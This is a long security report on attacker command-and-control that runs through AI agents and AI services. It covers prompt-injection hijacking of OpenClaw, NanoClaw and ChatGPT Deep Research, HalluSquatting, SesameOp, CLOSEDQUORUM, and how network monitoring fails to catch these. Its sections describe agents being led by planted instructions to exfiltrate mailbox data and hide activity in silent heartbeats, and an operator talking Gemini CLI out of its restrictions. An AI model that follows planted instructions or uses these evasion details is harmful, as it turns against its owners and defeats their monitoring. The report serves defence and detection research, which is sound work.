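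Zenity Labs' Telegram messages came to OpenClaw over the internet, but OpenClaw's settings now listed their sender as someone allowed to give orders. OpenClaw was using a chat integration in the normal way, and there was no suspicious web page for a defender to find. Fetching untrusted data is therefore also too narrow a description of what Zenity Labs did.

The attacker needs a repeatable way to get text into the model's input. One way is to plant a note that sends the agent to a web page, after which the attacker never needs to contact the victim again. Another is to use a chat account that nobody at the company added, which a defender who looks only for poisoned memories and odd web pages would miss.

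### Agent Commander and what goes wrong

In March 2026 Rehberger went from controlling one agent to controlling several. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* introduces a C2 server that sends all its orders in natural language. Rehberger enrolled the agents Kimi Claw through a document, OpenClaw through an email that no person had to open, and NanoClaw through a website. OpenClaw checked in at each heartbeat. NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so the planted text got it to create a scheduled task instead. In one test, OpenClaw followed Rehberger's request to go to an Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it.

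The design of these products made the attack easier. OpenClaw can finish a heartbeat without sending the user a message, and Rehberger found that hiding activity this way worked surprisingly well. Owners also often run the heartbeat on a weaker model to save money, so the planted instructions are less likely to raise suspicion. NanoClaw did not specify a default model, and Rehberger thought it had fallen back on a much older version of Claude, which was very easy to hijack.

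Even so, the hijacked agents did not always follow their instructions. Some carried out only part of their heartbeat instructions, and one eventually stopped following them. Another OpenClaw agent identified the planted instructions later, while condensing the day's notes into a memory file. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, caught more of the attempts, although Rehberger eventually found reliable ways past it. Rehberger's post gives no measured success rates, and Rehberger calls its figure of about 50% for future attacks a random number.

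Rehberger suggests that the more often an agent follows malicious steps, the more it may treat them as normal. This is plausible because a history full of the same task makes the task look routine. But the agent that stopped complying is evidence against it, and a handful of agents is too few to show which behavior is more typical.

### What interpretation gives the attacker, and what it costs

An attacker using a conventional implant has to know which commands to send, and these differ between operating systems. With a hijacked agent, the attacker can describe the result they want and the agent works out the steps. Rehberger's examples include a single request to survey a machine and write an executive summary of it, and a request to watch other companies' websites for changes. The agent can also recover from small problems, as Claude did when it went looking for the missing download. Rehberger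 expects this to reduce the expertise attackers need.

In exchange, the attacker gives up precision. Suppose an order takes five steps and the agent gets each one right nine times out of ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that it completes the whole order correctly is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

These numbers are invented, and an agent that notices its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. Long orders still have this problem, and a failure may be hard to recognise remotely. An implant that can't find a file can return an error code, but an agent may return a neat summary that leaves out half the files, and the attacker may have no independent way to check it.

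The attacker's instructions may also stop working if the owner switches the agent to a stronger model or the vendor updates the existing one. An attacker who controls many agents would face this problem across different models and settings at once.

### HalluSquatting and the botnet that nobody built

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could reach many agents without sending anything to their owners. When a user asks a coding agent to download a project by name, the model may have to guess which GitHub account hosts it. The models tested invented an account name for 92% of recent popular projects, and they often invented the same one. An attacker could register that name in advance, put malicious instructions there and wait for agents to download them. The researchers call this adversarial hallucination squatting, or HalluSquatting.

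OpenClaw skills had the same weakness. The researchers made 40 attempts to install one popular skill, ten with each of four models. The agent never picked the right one, and in 38 attempts it chose the same unregistered name.

For an attack to succeed, the agent must fetch the planted resource and then follow the instructions in it. In one test, Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, fetched the resource in 10 of 20 trials and ran the planted code in 4 of those 10, for an overall success rate of 20%. Overall rates ranged from 20% to 65% across the coding agents and from 40% to 100% across OpenClaw and two similar assistants. Each figure comes from only 10 or 20 trials.

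The paper's proposed bots are reverse shells, which are connections from a victim's machine that give the attacker a command line, although the title could suggest a network of agents that take orders in prose. The agent's model helps install the reverse shell and then plays no further part, much as in the Claude Computer Use demonstration. The researchers published only harmless projects and skills, ran the malicious skill on their own machine, and did not build a botnet.

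Their tests provide the reliability measurements that Rehberger's post lacks, though only for a single planted task. Once installed, the malicious skill opened a reverse shell in all ten trials for four of the five combinations of assistant and model. With OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 Codex, it succeeded in four of ten, because that model fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them and sometimes refused. The attack's reliability can therefore depend on which model the owner chose.

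### What researchers have found in the wild

All of the prompt-level channels above were demonstrations, but planted instructions do exist on live websites, and several groups have searched for them. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes twelve cases and 22 techniques for hiding or wording the instructions. One page contained instructions to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another had instructions to buy running shoes. A scam advertisement contained hidden text meant to get it past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such text working against a deployed reviewer.

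Much of what Unit 42 found was closer to mischief or protest. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, and one page asked for the word "cabbage" five million times. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% and attempts to get past content moderation 9.5%. Unit 42 does not list continuing control of an agent among the aims.

Other searches have found a similar mixture. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* covers ten verified cases, including fraud, data destruction and theft of API keys. Forcepoint found them by searching for a few stock phrases, so it would tend to miss more carefully worded ones. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google searched a collection of two to three billion crawled pages a month, but focused on static sites and left out social media.

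A planted instruction does nothing unless a model follows it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) found that smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received web content as plain text, and less often when the input kept the page's structure. This is far below the rates in the OpenClaw demonstrations, where researchers wrote and refined their instructions for one product. The low compliance rate is also a reason to doubt McCauley and colleagues' warning that one effective post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could immediately give an attacker access to potentially millions of bots. Moltbook had about 1.5 million registered agents at the time, but they would not all have responded the same way.

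The known criminal attacks on OpenClaw users involve conventional malware. McCauley and colleagues report that malicious skills on ClawHub, a public repository of OpenClaw add-ons, told agents to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords from Macs. Spira and colleagues cite a separate investigation that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. The botnet operator in Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* moved to new C2 infrastructure in six minutes with help from the operator's own AI assistant, not a victim's.

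*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing prompt injection tools aimed at AI agents. Such tools could give an attacker the foothold for a control channel, but selling or using them would not by itself show that anyone had set one up. None of these reports documents a criminal who kept directing a victim's agent through prompts.

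That gap is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the searches were not designed to find it. A web crawl can reveal a page with planted instructions, but not which agents read it, whether they saved anything or whether they came back. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples and found only 12 on customers' machines, which suggests that most AI-related malware is still experimental. But those samples are program files, and a hijacked agent may not involve a malicious file at all. The records from customers' machines also end in June 2025, months before OpenClaw existed. The best evidence of a prompt-level channel would be in the agent's memory, settings and record of past prompts, which neither web crawls nor malware collections cover.

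## Malware that uses AI services as a relay or a decision maker

Malware collections include conventional malicious programs that depend on an AI service while they run. Some use the service only to pass messages, while others ask a language model what to do next. Analysts can take these programs apart, so how they work is much better documented than how hijacked agents work, about which the collections reveal little.

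### SesameOp, a backdoor that used no model

Microsoft's incident response team found SesameOp in July 2025, while helping an organisation after intruders had been in its network for several months. The intruders had set up web shells, which are scripts on a server that run the commands they receive. Malicious processes elsewhere on the network sent these commands.

These processes ran inside tools from Visual Studio, Microsoft's software for programmers. The intruders had made the tools load malicious libraries, or files of ready-made code. When the team searched for other Visual Studio tools loading unusual libraries, it found more malicious files, including SesameOp. Microsoft concluded that the intruders wanted long-term access for spying. Microsoft's account mentions no alarm about traffic to OpenAI, so evidence from the machines, not the network, exposed this channel.

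The SesameOp malware communicated through OpenAI's Assistants API, which developers used to build custom assistants on OpenAI's models. Each assistant had a description field and a field for instructions on how the model should behave. The attackers used one field to show whether the malware should wait or collect a command, and the other to show where the command was. SesameOp fetched the encrypted command, deleted it from the account, decrypted it and ran it. It then left the encrypted results in the same account for the attackers to collect.

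After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI identified and disabled an API key and an account that the attackers had probably used. The attackers had built the key into the malware, so any copy with that key would have lost its channel. The investigation confirmed that the account had made only a limited number of API calls and had not used OpenAI's models.

The attackers' orders in SesameOp were script code, although people often cite it as a case of natural-language C2. The name of its main component, which begins with "OpenAIAgent", may have encouraged this, but the component used none of OpenAI's tools for building agents. A filter that searched the messages for suspicious sentences would have found only scrambled text. Microsoft instead gives defenders a query that lists which programs on their machines contact OpenAI.

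### A relay with no account to close

The attackers behind SesameOp needed an account, which could be disabled. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) demonstrated a relay that needs neither an account nor an API key. The researchers used Microsoft Copilot and xAI's Grok, both of which people could use on the web without logging in. Their test program had the assistant open a website that the researchers controlled, which let the program send data out and receive a command back. The command opened the Windows calculator, a common and harmless way to prove that code has run.

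When attackers pass messages through a service such as Gmail or Dropbox, the provider can usually block the account or revoke the key. With anonymous web access, there is no key to revoke and perhaps no account to block. Providers can still require logins or restrict which pages an assistant will open, but these measures affect every user, whereas disabling SesameOp's account affected only the attackers.

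The attackers would also still need their own website. The victim's network would show a connection to Copilot or Grok, whose servers would then contact the attackers' site. Blocking that site at the victim's firewall would therefore have no effect, but blocking it at Microsoft or xAI could work. Check Point Research asks AI providers to give companies more control over the outside addresses that assistants open, and more information about them. It also advises companies to watch for automated use of AI websites.

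The researchers reported the technique to the security teams at Microsoft and xAI. They published no response from either company and did not say whether either had changed its assistant.

Unlike SesameOp, this relay uses a language model and a request in ordinary prose. But the model only fetches and repeats the command, and the malware carries it out, so the demonstration is an AI relay and not a hijacked agent. Relaying commands through a model may even make the channel less reliable, since the malware might be unable to run a command that the assistant had reworded.

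### Orders left in an agent's memory

In November 2026, *Living off the AI*, by the security company Darktrace, described a channel that is harder to classify. The research used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude's memory stores, which keep notes for an agent to read in later sessions. Zorz (2026) reports in *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* that the researchers steered the agent by using stolen API keys to access these stores. They then moved a 1 GB file out through Anthropic's API.

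Darktrace's test used Anthropic's services for both orders and results, whereas ZombAI needed a separate site for each. A company that lets its developers use Claude would already have approved connections to those services.

This was a laboratory test, and it required a serious break-in first. Application Security Standards' *Protect AI API Keys Like Production Credentials to Prevent Breach* says an attacker would need access to a developer's machine to get the keys. The test exploited no flaw in Claude. A background service on the target machine started Claude Code.

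Like SesameOp's OpenAI account, the memory store held messages until the other side collected them. But here Claude Code read the messages and acted on them, so the test belongs with the hijacked agents in how orders were given. The background service makes the test look more like an implant on the machine, because the attacker has to add something that starts the agent.

Darktrace's detection advice is for companies trying to identify their own compromised agents, and the set-up suggests several things to investigate. These include a coding agent that starts as a background service with no developer at the keyboard, an API key used from an unfamiliar location, and a note in shared memory that nobody on the team wrote. The size of the stolen file might also stand out, because 1 GB of plain text would hold about 170 million words at roughly six bytes per English word, far more than a developer's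 prompts in a day.

None of these signs is conclusive, because companies run coding agents unattended on purpose and developers sometimes upload large files. Application Security Standards recommends controlling and monitoring AI keys as strictly as other credentials that protect live systems, which would at least make unusual use easier to notice.

### CLOSEDQUORUM and the vote on what to do next

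In all of these cases, a person still had to write the orders. CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows implant designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, has no human operator once it is running. The security group Cisco Talos described it in September 2026. It queries up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini) for its next action.

The models cannot ask for anything they like. They choose from a short list of actions, and the implant contains ordinary code for carrying them out. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists several of the choices:

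| Vote | What the implant does |
|---|---|
| Steal | Runs three data-theft functions at once |
| Inject | Creates malicious code and hides it inside another process |
| Persist | Arranges to survive on the machine |
| Move | Nothing, because the sample contains no code for this choice |

The implant queries the models one at a time and follows the choice with the most votes. For example, if DeepSeek and Mistral vote to steal, Qwen votes to persist and Gemini refuses to answer, the implant steals. If the vote is tied, the implant follows DeepSeek's choice.

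This rule gives DeepSeek more influence than an equal vote would. When all four models answer, its choice can lose only if no other model agrees with it and at least two of the others agree with each other. DeepSeek's choice wins if the models split two-two or all disagree.

The other models are useful mainly as spares. Fetterman explains that having four makes a decision more likely when one or two are unavailable or refuse. If each failed to answer one time in five, and the failures were independent, all four would fail together in this share of rounds:

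0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

That is about one round in 625. Refusals probably aren't independent, though, because a request that looks malicious to one model may look malicious to the others. If all the models fail, the implant takes no action, waits and tries again.

Nobody outside the developer's circle is known to have seen the whole system work. The publicly distributed copy contained placeholder API keys and a dummy webhook (an address for sending automatic messages to another service). Fetterman worked out the decision loop by reading the code. Development copies showed that the developer could insert real keys when building the program, so a working version may exist. Talos linked the developer to posts on criminal forums about stolen payment cards, but could not confirm that anyone had used CLOSEDQUORUM against a victim.

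### Whether the models add anything

Fetterman argues that CLOSEDQUORUM matters because it moves a whole phase of an attack from a person to a machine. The implant can continue without a human operator, who has to sleep and can attend to only so many victims. The short list of actions makes this practical, since a model that only has to pick one word has fewer ways to go wrong than a model writing commands from scratch.

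Password-stealing malware has worked without an operator for years. A fixed script could steal the passwords, arrange to survive a restart and then wait, without consulting AI models from four companies. In February, Check Point Research judged AI-driven malware more broadly to be largely experimental, inconsistent or easy to reproduce with ordinary decision rules. CLOSEDQUORUM's three working choices fit that description well. The models might choose a better moment or order for each action, but without a recorded run there is no evidence that they would.

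Check Point Research expects models to become more useful to attackers for sorting through what they find. A model could judge which of a thousand infected machines belongs to a bank, or which few files on a server are worth stealing. Such judgments would be harder to make with a fixed script. They could also make an attack harder to detect, because copying ten files creates less activity than copying ten thousand.

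The first reports from real attacks describe noisier tools. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers a November finding by Google's Threat Intelligence Group about a system called exploit_agent. According to Google, such tools can succeed without human help, but they give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of forensic traces. This finding is better evidence than CLOSEDQUORUM that attackers are handing decisions to AI, although an automated attack need not include an implant that gets its commands from a model.

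### What the implant gives away by asking

An implant that consults commercial models no longer needs a C2 server run by the attacker, so defenders have no suspicious server address to block. But relying on the models creates other weaknesses. Decipher quotes Fetterman's list, which includes refusals, rate limits, malformed answers and the predictable tie-break. A working copy would also need valid API keys. An analyst who captured one could extract the keys and report them to the providers, which could then disable them, as OpenAI did with SesameOp's.

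Malware can also attract attention by contacting several AI services. Many legitimate programs contact DeepSeek, Mistral or Gemini, but Talos notes that far fewer contact several of them while also reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, or injecting code into another program. Talos therefore recommends looking for these behaviors together instead of blocking the AI companies' domains.

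An attacker could avoid the AI providers by packing a model into the implant. Even a small language model usually takes up hundreds of megabytes, compared with 16.4 MB for the CLOSEDQUORUM file, and would slow down the victim's machine whenever it ran. Check Point Research expects most attackers to keep calling remote models for this reason.

### An agent that looked for other people's models

A third option is to use a stranger's model. In October 2026 the security company Symantec reported an attack agent that searches the internet for unprotected models and uses them to plan attacks on other systems, steal passwords and install cryptocurrency miners (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). The model's owner pays for the computing, and the attackers need no account that a provider could ban.

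In June, the cloud security company Sysdig saw an attacker use an exposed model in a similar way. Attackers have many potential targets, as Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models.

Symantec caught the agent with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. The operators believed a real model would answer, so they sent the decoy their entire working prompt. The prompt came with about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, copying databases and controlling a botnet. It allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

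That figure is a limit set in the instructions, not a count of the agent's actions. The decoy recorded the request without running any of the tools, so the capture shows what the operators wanted but very little about how well it worked. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests in total. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most were searches for exposed models and settings files or attempts to use stolen keys, so the total does not show how many people use this particular agent.

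Of the three arrangements, this case comes closest to model-directed malware. In Symantec's words, the model "plans and drives the attack", while conventional modules do the scanning, break-ins and mining. Unlike Symantec's agent, CLOSEDQUORUM runs on the victim's machine and contacts the models from there. Symantec's agent involves two victims, the owner of the exposed model and the organisation under attack. The latter might find a miner on its servers without ever seeing a connection to an AI service.

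### The botnet run through Gemini CLI

In the botnet whose operator gave orders in Russian, the AI agent was the attacker's own, so the case fits none of the three arrangements. Trend Micro analysed 200 session logs from March and April 2026, in which the operator used Gemini CLI to manage eight computers at a dental clinic.

The clinic's computers ran an ordinary PowerShell script that requested commands from a server every five seconds. At that rate, each computer would check in 17,280 times a day at almost perfectly regular intervals, which would be very easy for a timing test to detect. The script's code was not disguised. The server was not an AI service, though Trend Micro thinks the operator may have chosen its web addresses to resemble traffic to one.

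Firewalls and antivirus programs had begun to block the botnet's earlier connections, so the operator moved to a new server. The new server was running in six minutes, but the computers did not all reconnect until two hours and forty minutes after the move began, partly because the operator took a break and partly because the old server was still receiving some of the traffic. The agent identified the problem with the old server and told the operator to switch it off.

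The agent made the botnet easier to rebuild. The instructions it needed to recreate the whole system fitted into three text files totalling about 5 KB, so the operator could easily replace a lost server. Trend Micro therefore advises defenders to follow any takedown with network blocking and to watch for infected machines trying to reconnect. The operator still depended on a model that could refuse requests. According to the logs, the operator persuaded the agent to drop many of its restrictions, but gave up on the idea of a self-spreading program after the agent refused to write one.

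### Who ends up with the text

In each case some of the evidence reaches a party other than the victim:

| Case | What the AI service receives | Who could hold a copy |
|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Encrypted orders and results | OpenAI |
| Check Point Research's relay | A request to open a page, and the page's reply | Microsoft or xAI |
| Darktrace's test | Notes that steer the agent, and the stolen file | Anthropic |
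| CLOSEDQUORUM | Requests to choose an action | Up to four model providers |
| Symantec's agent | The attackers' full instructions and list of tools | The owner of the exposed model |
| Gemini CLI botnet | The operator's requests in Russian | Google, and anyone who obtains the operator's logs |

SesameOp's attackers could encrypt their orders because OpenAI's service only had to store them. OpenAI held copies and could see that an account was exchanging messages, but could not read them. Malware that uses a model to make decisions has to send it requests in readable form. The attacker can hide these requests from the victim's network with ordinary web encryption, but not from whoever runs the model. This is why Symantec's researchers could obtain the October agent's instructions in readable form without breaking any encryption or finding an infected machine.

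## What network monitoring can still see

Symantec got a readable copy of the attacker's text through its decoy, but few victims will. Most companies have to work from their own network records. The table below compares how well each signal works against a compromised agent with how well it works against an ordinary implant. "Kept" means it works about as well, with the same weaknesses. The marks are judgments based on the documented cases, since nobody has measured the differences.

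| Signal | Hijacked agent | AI relay | Model-directed malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known malicious address | Weakened: the orders may come from a trusted service | Lost: the victim's machine contacts only the AI service | Weakened: decisions come from AI companies, though stolen data may go to a listed address |
| New destination | Weakened: a new site stands out only if the agent rarely visits new sites | Weakened: the AI service may be familiar to the company | Weakened: the same applies, though few programs contact several AI services |
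| Software fingerprint | Lost: the agent's usual software makes the connection | Weakened: the malware may connect through a browser | Kept: the implant makes its own connections |
| Regular timing | Lost: healthy agents run on the same schedule | Weakened: other programs also contact AI services regularly | Weakened: other programs also contact AI services regularly |
| Amount and direction of data | Weakened: agents routinely upload documents to their models | Weakened: uploads to AI services are common | Kept: stolen data still has to leave |
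| Payload signature | Lost: the orders have no fixed format | Weakened: the format may be fixed, but the attacker can encrypt it | Kept if the company decrypts traffic: the implant may reuse the same request |
| Program paired with destination | Weakened: the agent is supposed to contact its model | Kept, unless the malware works through a browser | Kept: an unfamiliar program contacts AI services |

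### An agent that wakes every 30 minutes

Suppose the accountant's company runs 200 agents on OpenClaw's default heartbeat, and an attacker has hijacked one of them. Every agent wakes 48 times a day and contacts its model provider each time. For each agent, the gaps between connections are close to 30 minutes, so their coefficient of variation is close to zero. A test for regular connections would flag the hijacked agent along with 199 healthy ones. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the hijacked agent keeps the same schedule as the rest.

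A compromised agent may make slightly more requests per wake-up than an uncompromised one. An agent with nothing to do can finish after one request to its model. If a planted note sends it to a web page, it needs at least one more request, because the model has to read the page before acting on it. But an uncompromised agent that finds new mail also makes extra requests, so the defender would learn only that the agent was busy.

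Timing becomes useful again when the defender looks at each destination separately. If the hijacked agent checks the attacker's page at every wake-up, the logs contain a second series of 48 connections a day, from one machine to a site that nobody else in the company visits. Oprea and colleagues built their detector to find regular connections to rarely visited sites like this one. If the agent checks the page only once a day, as Rehberger first planned for ZombAI, a week of logs contains seven visits, which is too few for most timing tests, so the defender has to notice instead that the destination is new.

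### Where the orders come from

How much a new destination reveals depends on the agent's job. An agent that sorts invoices might need only the mail server, the accounting system and its model provider, so a fourth address would stand out. An agent that researches suppliers might open hundreds of unfamiliar sites a week, so the defender would have to look for one that it keeps returning to.

The demonstrations also differ in how visible they would have been to a defender. McCauley and colleagues had OpenClaw visit their own server, which almost no company's network would have contacted before. Zenity Labs used Telegram, which would stand out only in an office that doesn't normally use it. ZombAI's orders were on GitHub, which many companies' programmers use every day.

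Darktrace's laboratory test is the hardest case for network monitoring because the finished channel used only an address that Claude Code already contacted to reach its model. But Zorz reports that the agent also explored other machines on the test network, so monitoring internal traffic might have caught activity that a log of outside destinations would miss.

A visible connection also helps defenders only if someone is monitoring the traffic. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that few small and medium-sized firms restrict outgoing traffic to approved destinations, and that they generally won't notice C2 traffic. It estimates that an attacker has a 90% chance of establishing a working channel at such a firm, with a plausible range of 80% to 100%. These figures are for conventional C2, but there is no obvious reason why a firm that misses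 connections to an implant's server would notice an agent's visit to a web page.

### Which program made the connection

A firewall log can show that a laptop contacted OpenAI, but usually not which program made the connection. Microsoft's published query identifies the program using data from Microsoft's endpoint security software. For each program that contacted `api.openai.com`, the query counts the connections, the days with a connection and the devices.

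The query might show a code editor connecting from 300 devices every working day and a Visual Studio utility connecting from a single server. The utility deserves attention, even though both programs are legitimate and contacted the same reputable address. SesameOp would have appeared roughly like the utility, since it ran inside a Visual Studio tool. The query covers only OpenAI's API, so detecting a relay through another company's service would require a different version.

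Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested how much the destination adds. They wanted to find AI agents that employees had installed without approval, and they argue that behavior alone can't identify them. Agents stay connected to an outside service while they run commands, but a script that installs software can do the same. For any agent, one can write what they call a behavioral twin, the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. If a detector *f* uses only behavior, written β, then for an agent *a* and its twin *b*:

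if β(a) = β(b), then f(a) = f(b)

If a harmless program creates the same processes and connections as an agent, a detector that relies only on those signals must either flag both or miss both. The researchers built three of these harmless twins and ran them on a Windows workstation with 12 artificial agents and six other harmless workloads. Two rules based only on processes and connections flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged none of the harmless workloads and found every agent in at least three of five runs.

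That result somewhat overstates the detector's performance, because the researchers had corrected it after seeing it fail on some of the same cases. The detector also had trouble identifying services that share internet addresses with other websites. To identify these, it relied on the laptop's temporary record of recent name lookups, which kept the relevant entry for only one to five minutes. The detector is meant to scan once an hour, and a single scan detected an intermittently connected agent only about a third of the time.

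Pairing works well against a relay or model-directed malware because the malware usually adds a combination of program and destination that the company has never seen before. A hijacked agent adds no new combination when it contacts its model, since it is still the approved agent contacting the approved provider. If its orders also arrive through a service it already uses, it behaves like a healthy agent and contacts the same destinations until it does something unusual. Pairing can still show the agent opening a site outside its normal work, or an agent that nobody approved.

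Some agents run their model on the same machine and contact no provider, so the 48 daily connections don't appear in the network logs. This may help the defender, because there would be less other traffic to obscure a visit to the attacker's page.

### What encryption leaves visible

TLS hides the words of an order from anyone watching the network, but not how much data each side sends or when. The server's name has also traditionally been visible in the opening message. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name, although Canale and Soulis point out that name lookups or the server's address may still identify the service.

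Message sizes reveal more than one might expect when a chatbot streams its answer, sending a few characters at a time so that the user can start reading. Common forms of TLS encryption add a constant amount to each piece:

encrypted size = original size + constant

If each encrypted piece is a constant 20 bytes longer than the text it carries, pieces of 23, 27 and 31 bytes contain 3, 7 and 11 bytes of text. An observer who can't read the text can still see the sequence of lengths and pauses, which depends partly on what the model wrote.

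*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested whether this sequence gives away the topic of a conversation. The researchers generated 100 phrasings of a question about one topic, the legality of money laundering. For each of 28 commercial models, they sent every phrasing 100 times, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers for each model to recognise the target topic, keeping back 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing.

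For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that reaches 100% when every target conversation ranks above every non-target one. (The paper's text gives the threshold as 98%, but only 12 models in its results exceed that.) The lowest score was 71%. Message sizes alone were enough for most models.

A real observer would have to find a rare topic in a lot of other traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that a classifier could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. They warn that this projection goes well beyond their test data. By a rough calculation, even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been in one test and none had caused a false alarm, the true false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that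 rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce about 2.6 false alarms, or 13 for every target conversation found if the classifier found 20% of them.

There are better reasons to doubt that the method would find attackers. The defender must choose a topic in advance and collect thousands of recorded examples, but doesn't know what an attacker will ask for. The topic may not be suspicious either. An order to list suppliers' bank details concerns the same subject as the invoices that the agent processes all day, and is malicious only because of who wrote it. The experiment also used single questions to chatbots, whereas an agent makes many requests in a row, each of which may include long instructions and the results of earlier steps. An order on a web page also reaches the agent through a different connection from the one that carries the model's reply.

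Providers are also working to remove the signal, because it threatens their users' privacy. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random amounts of filler to streamed replies. In a test on one model, filler reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five worked better on most of the models tested, though not on GPT-4o mini.

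Later work suggests that encrypted traffic still reveals a lot under controlled conditions. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) were 97.7% accurate at identifying which of ten models had produced a reply, and 76.7% accurate at identifying which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent, compared with about 17% for guessing. For teams of agents, they identified the type of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. But their classifiers always chose from a fixed list that included the right answer. A company's traffic includes activities that no such list covers, and an attacker's orders could fall under any ordinary category, such as summarising a document.

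### Error rates on agent traffic

In 2026, researchers published error rates for detecting malicious agent traffic, but the two main tests did not involve agents that had taken orders from an outsider. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) came closest in *ANT*. They recorded 3,114 runs of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In some runs the agents did ordinary work, and in others they wrote attack code, tried to escape a restricted environment or broke into a practice website. The researchers then tested 13 existing traffic analysis methods on 209 of the runs.

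All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, which sounds impressive until one looks at the mix of runs. Only 20 of the 209 were malicious, so a method that never raised an alarm would have been right 189 times:

189 ÷ 209 ≈ 0.904

The least accurate method scored exactly this and found three of the 20 malicious runs. Seven of the methods found fewer than half. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, found 17 and raised false alarms on 1.1% of harmless runs. With only 20 malicious runs, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 97%.

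As with MORTON, even a low false alarm rate is a burden when real cases are rare. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, Deep Fingerprinting would raise about 13 alarms for each correct one. Security teams already have many alarms to handle. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts, which were not limited to network monitoring, rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of the alerts were noise.

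Detection depended on the kind of misuse, which the average doesn't show. Four of the methods found nearly all the attacks on the practice website, which involved scanning and other distinctive traffic. The same four found none of the runs that wrote attack code or tried to escape, which looked like normal programming from outside. A hijacked agent that searches a mailbox and summarises what it finds would probably look normal too, although the study didn't test this.

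Li and colleagues hid the internet addresses from the classifiers so that they couldn't rely on them. A real defender would have those addresses and might do better. But a defender might also do worse, because the training and test runs came from the same 20 tasks, and an attacker is unlikely to stick to those.

*ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much better figures for a different threat, malicious code hidden inside the tools that agents use. An infected tool might send a chat message as requested while also contacting the attacker. The system decrypts traffic on the agent's machine, turns it into a list of events and passes these to a small language model. It reached an F1 score of 0.995 and raised false alarms on 0.8% of harmless recordings. The false alarm rate is more informative because the benchmark contains about 20 infected versions of tools for every clean one.

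The system benefits from a clear difference between a tool's purpose and its behavior, since a tool for sending chat messages has no reason to scan the network. A hijacked agent, however, can use an uninfected mail tool as its makers intended, but for the wrong person. Yuan and colleagues also left out code that waits before acting and tools that run on someone else's server. Their results suggest that decrypting traffic on the machine is worthwhile, but don't show that it would expose an agent following planted instructions.

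### Agents that run in a provider's cloud

All these methods assume that the agent's traffic crosses a network the company can monitor. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a 2025 demonstration in which the traffic bypassed any such network. The researchers connected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources and writes a report, to a Gmail account and sent that account an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent read the planted email, found an employee's name and address elsewhere in the mailbox, and sent them to a server the researchers controlled.

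Earlier attacks of this kind leaked data only when the user's machine loaded an image or other content, which created a connection from that machine. Here OpenAI's servers contacted the attacker's site directly. A company's web gateway and endpoint software would have recorded the employee's use of ChatGPT but not the theft, and the employee would have seen no sign of it.

The first versions of the email failed because the agent refused or its tools blocked the request, but the final version worked in every repeated test. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI had fixed it by early August and acknowledged it on 3 September.

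ShadowLeak was a single theft rather than a C2 channel, since the attacker sent one set of instructions and got one result. But if a cloud agent kept returning for new orders, those visits would also be missing from the company's logs. Even if the agent visited a blocklisted site at regular intervals, a detector on the company's network would have no connections to examine.

The evidence would be split among OpenAI, the customer and the attacker. OpenAI is in the best position to know which addresses its browsing tool opened and what the agent did beforehand. The planted email would normally still be in the customer's mailbox, but the customer would need to know which message to look for. The attacker's server would have a record of what it received. Radware recommends continuously comparing an agent's actions with what the user asked for, which the customer can do only if the provider supplies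 a record of those actions.

The same dependence can arise when the agent runs on the customer's own machine but the provider stores its orders. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, told Zorz that customers should check whether any agent platform lets them see changes to stored memory. He described such limits as trade-offs, not flaws. Darktrace had tested only Anthropic's platform.

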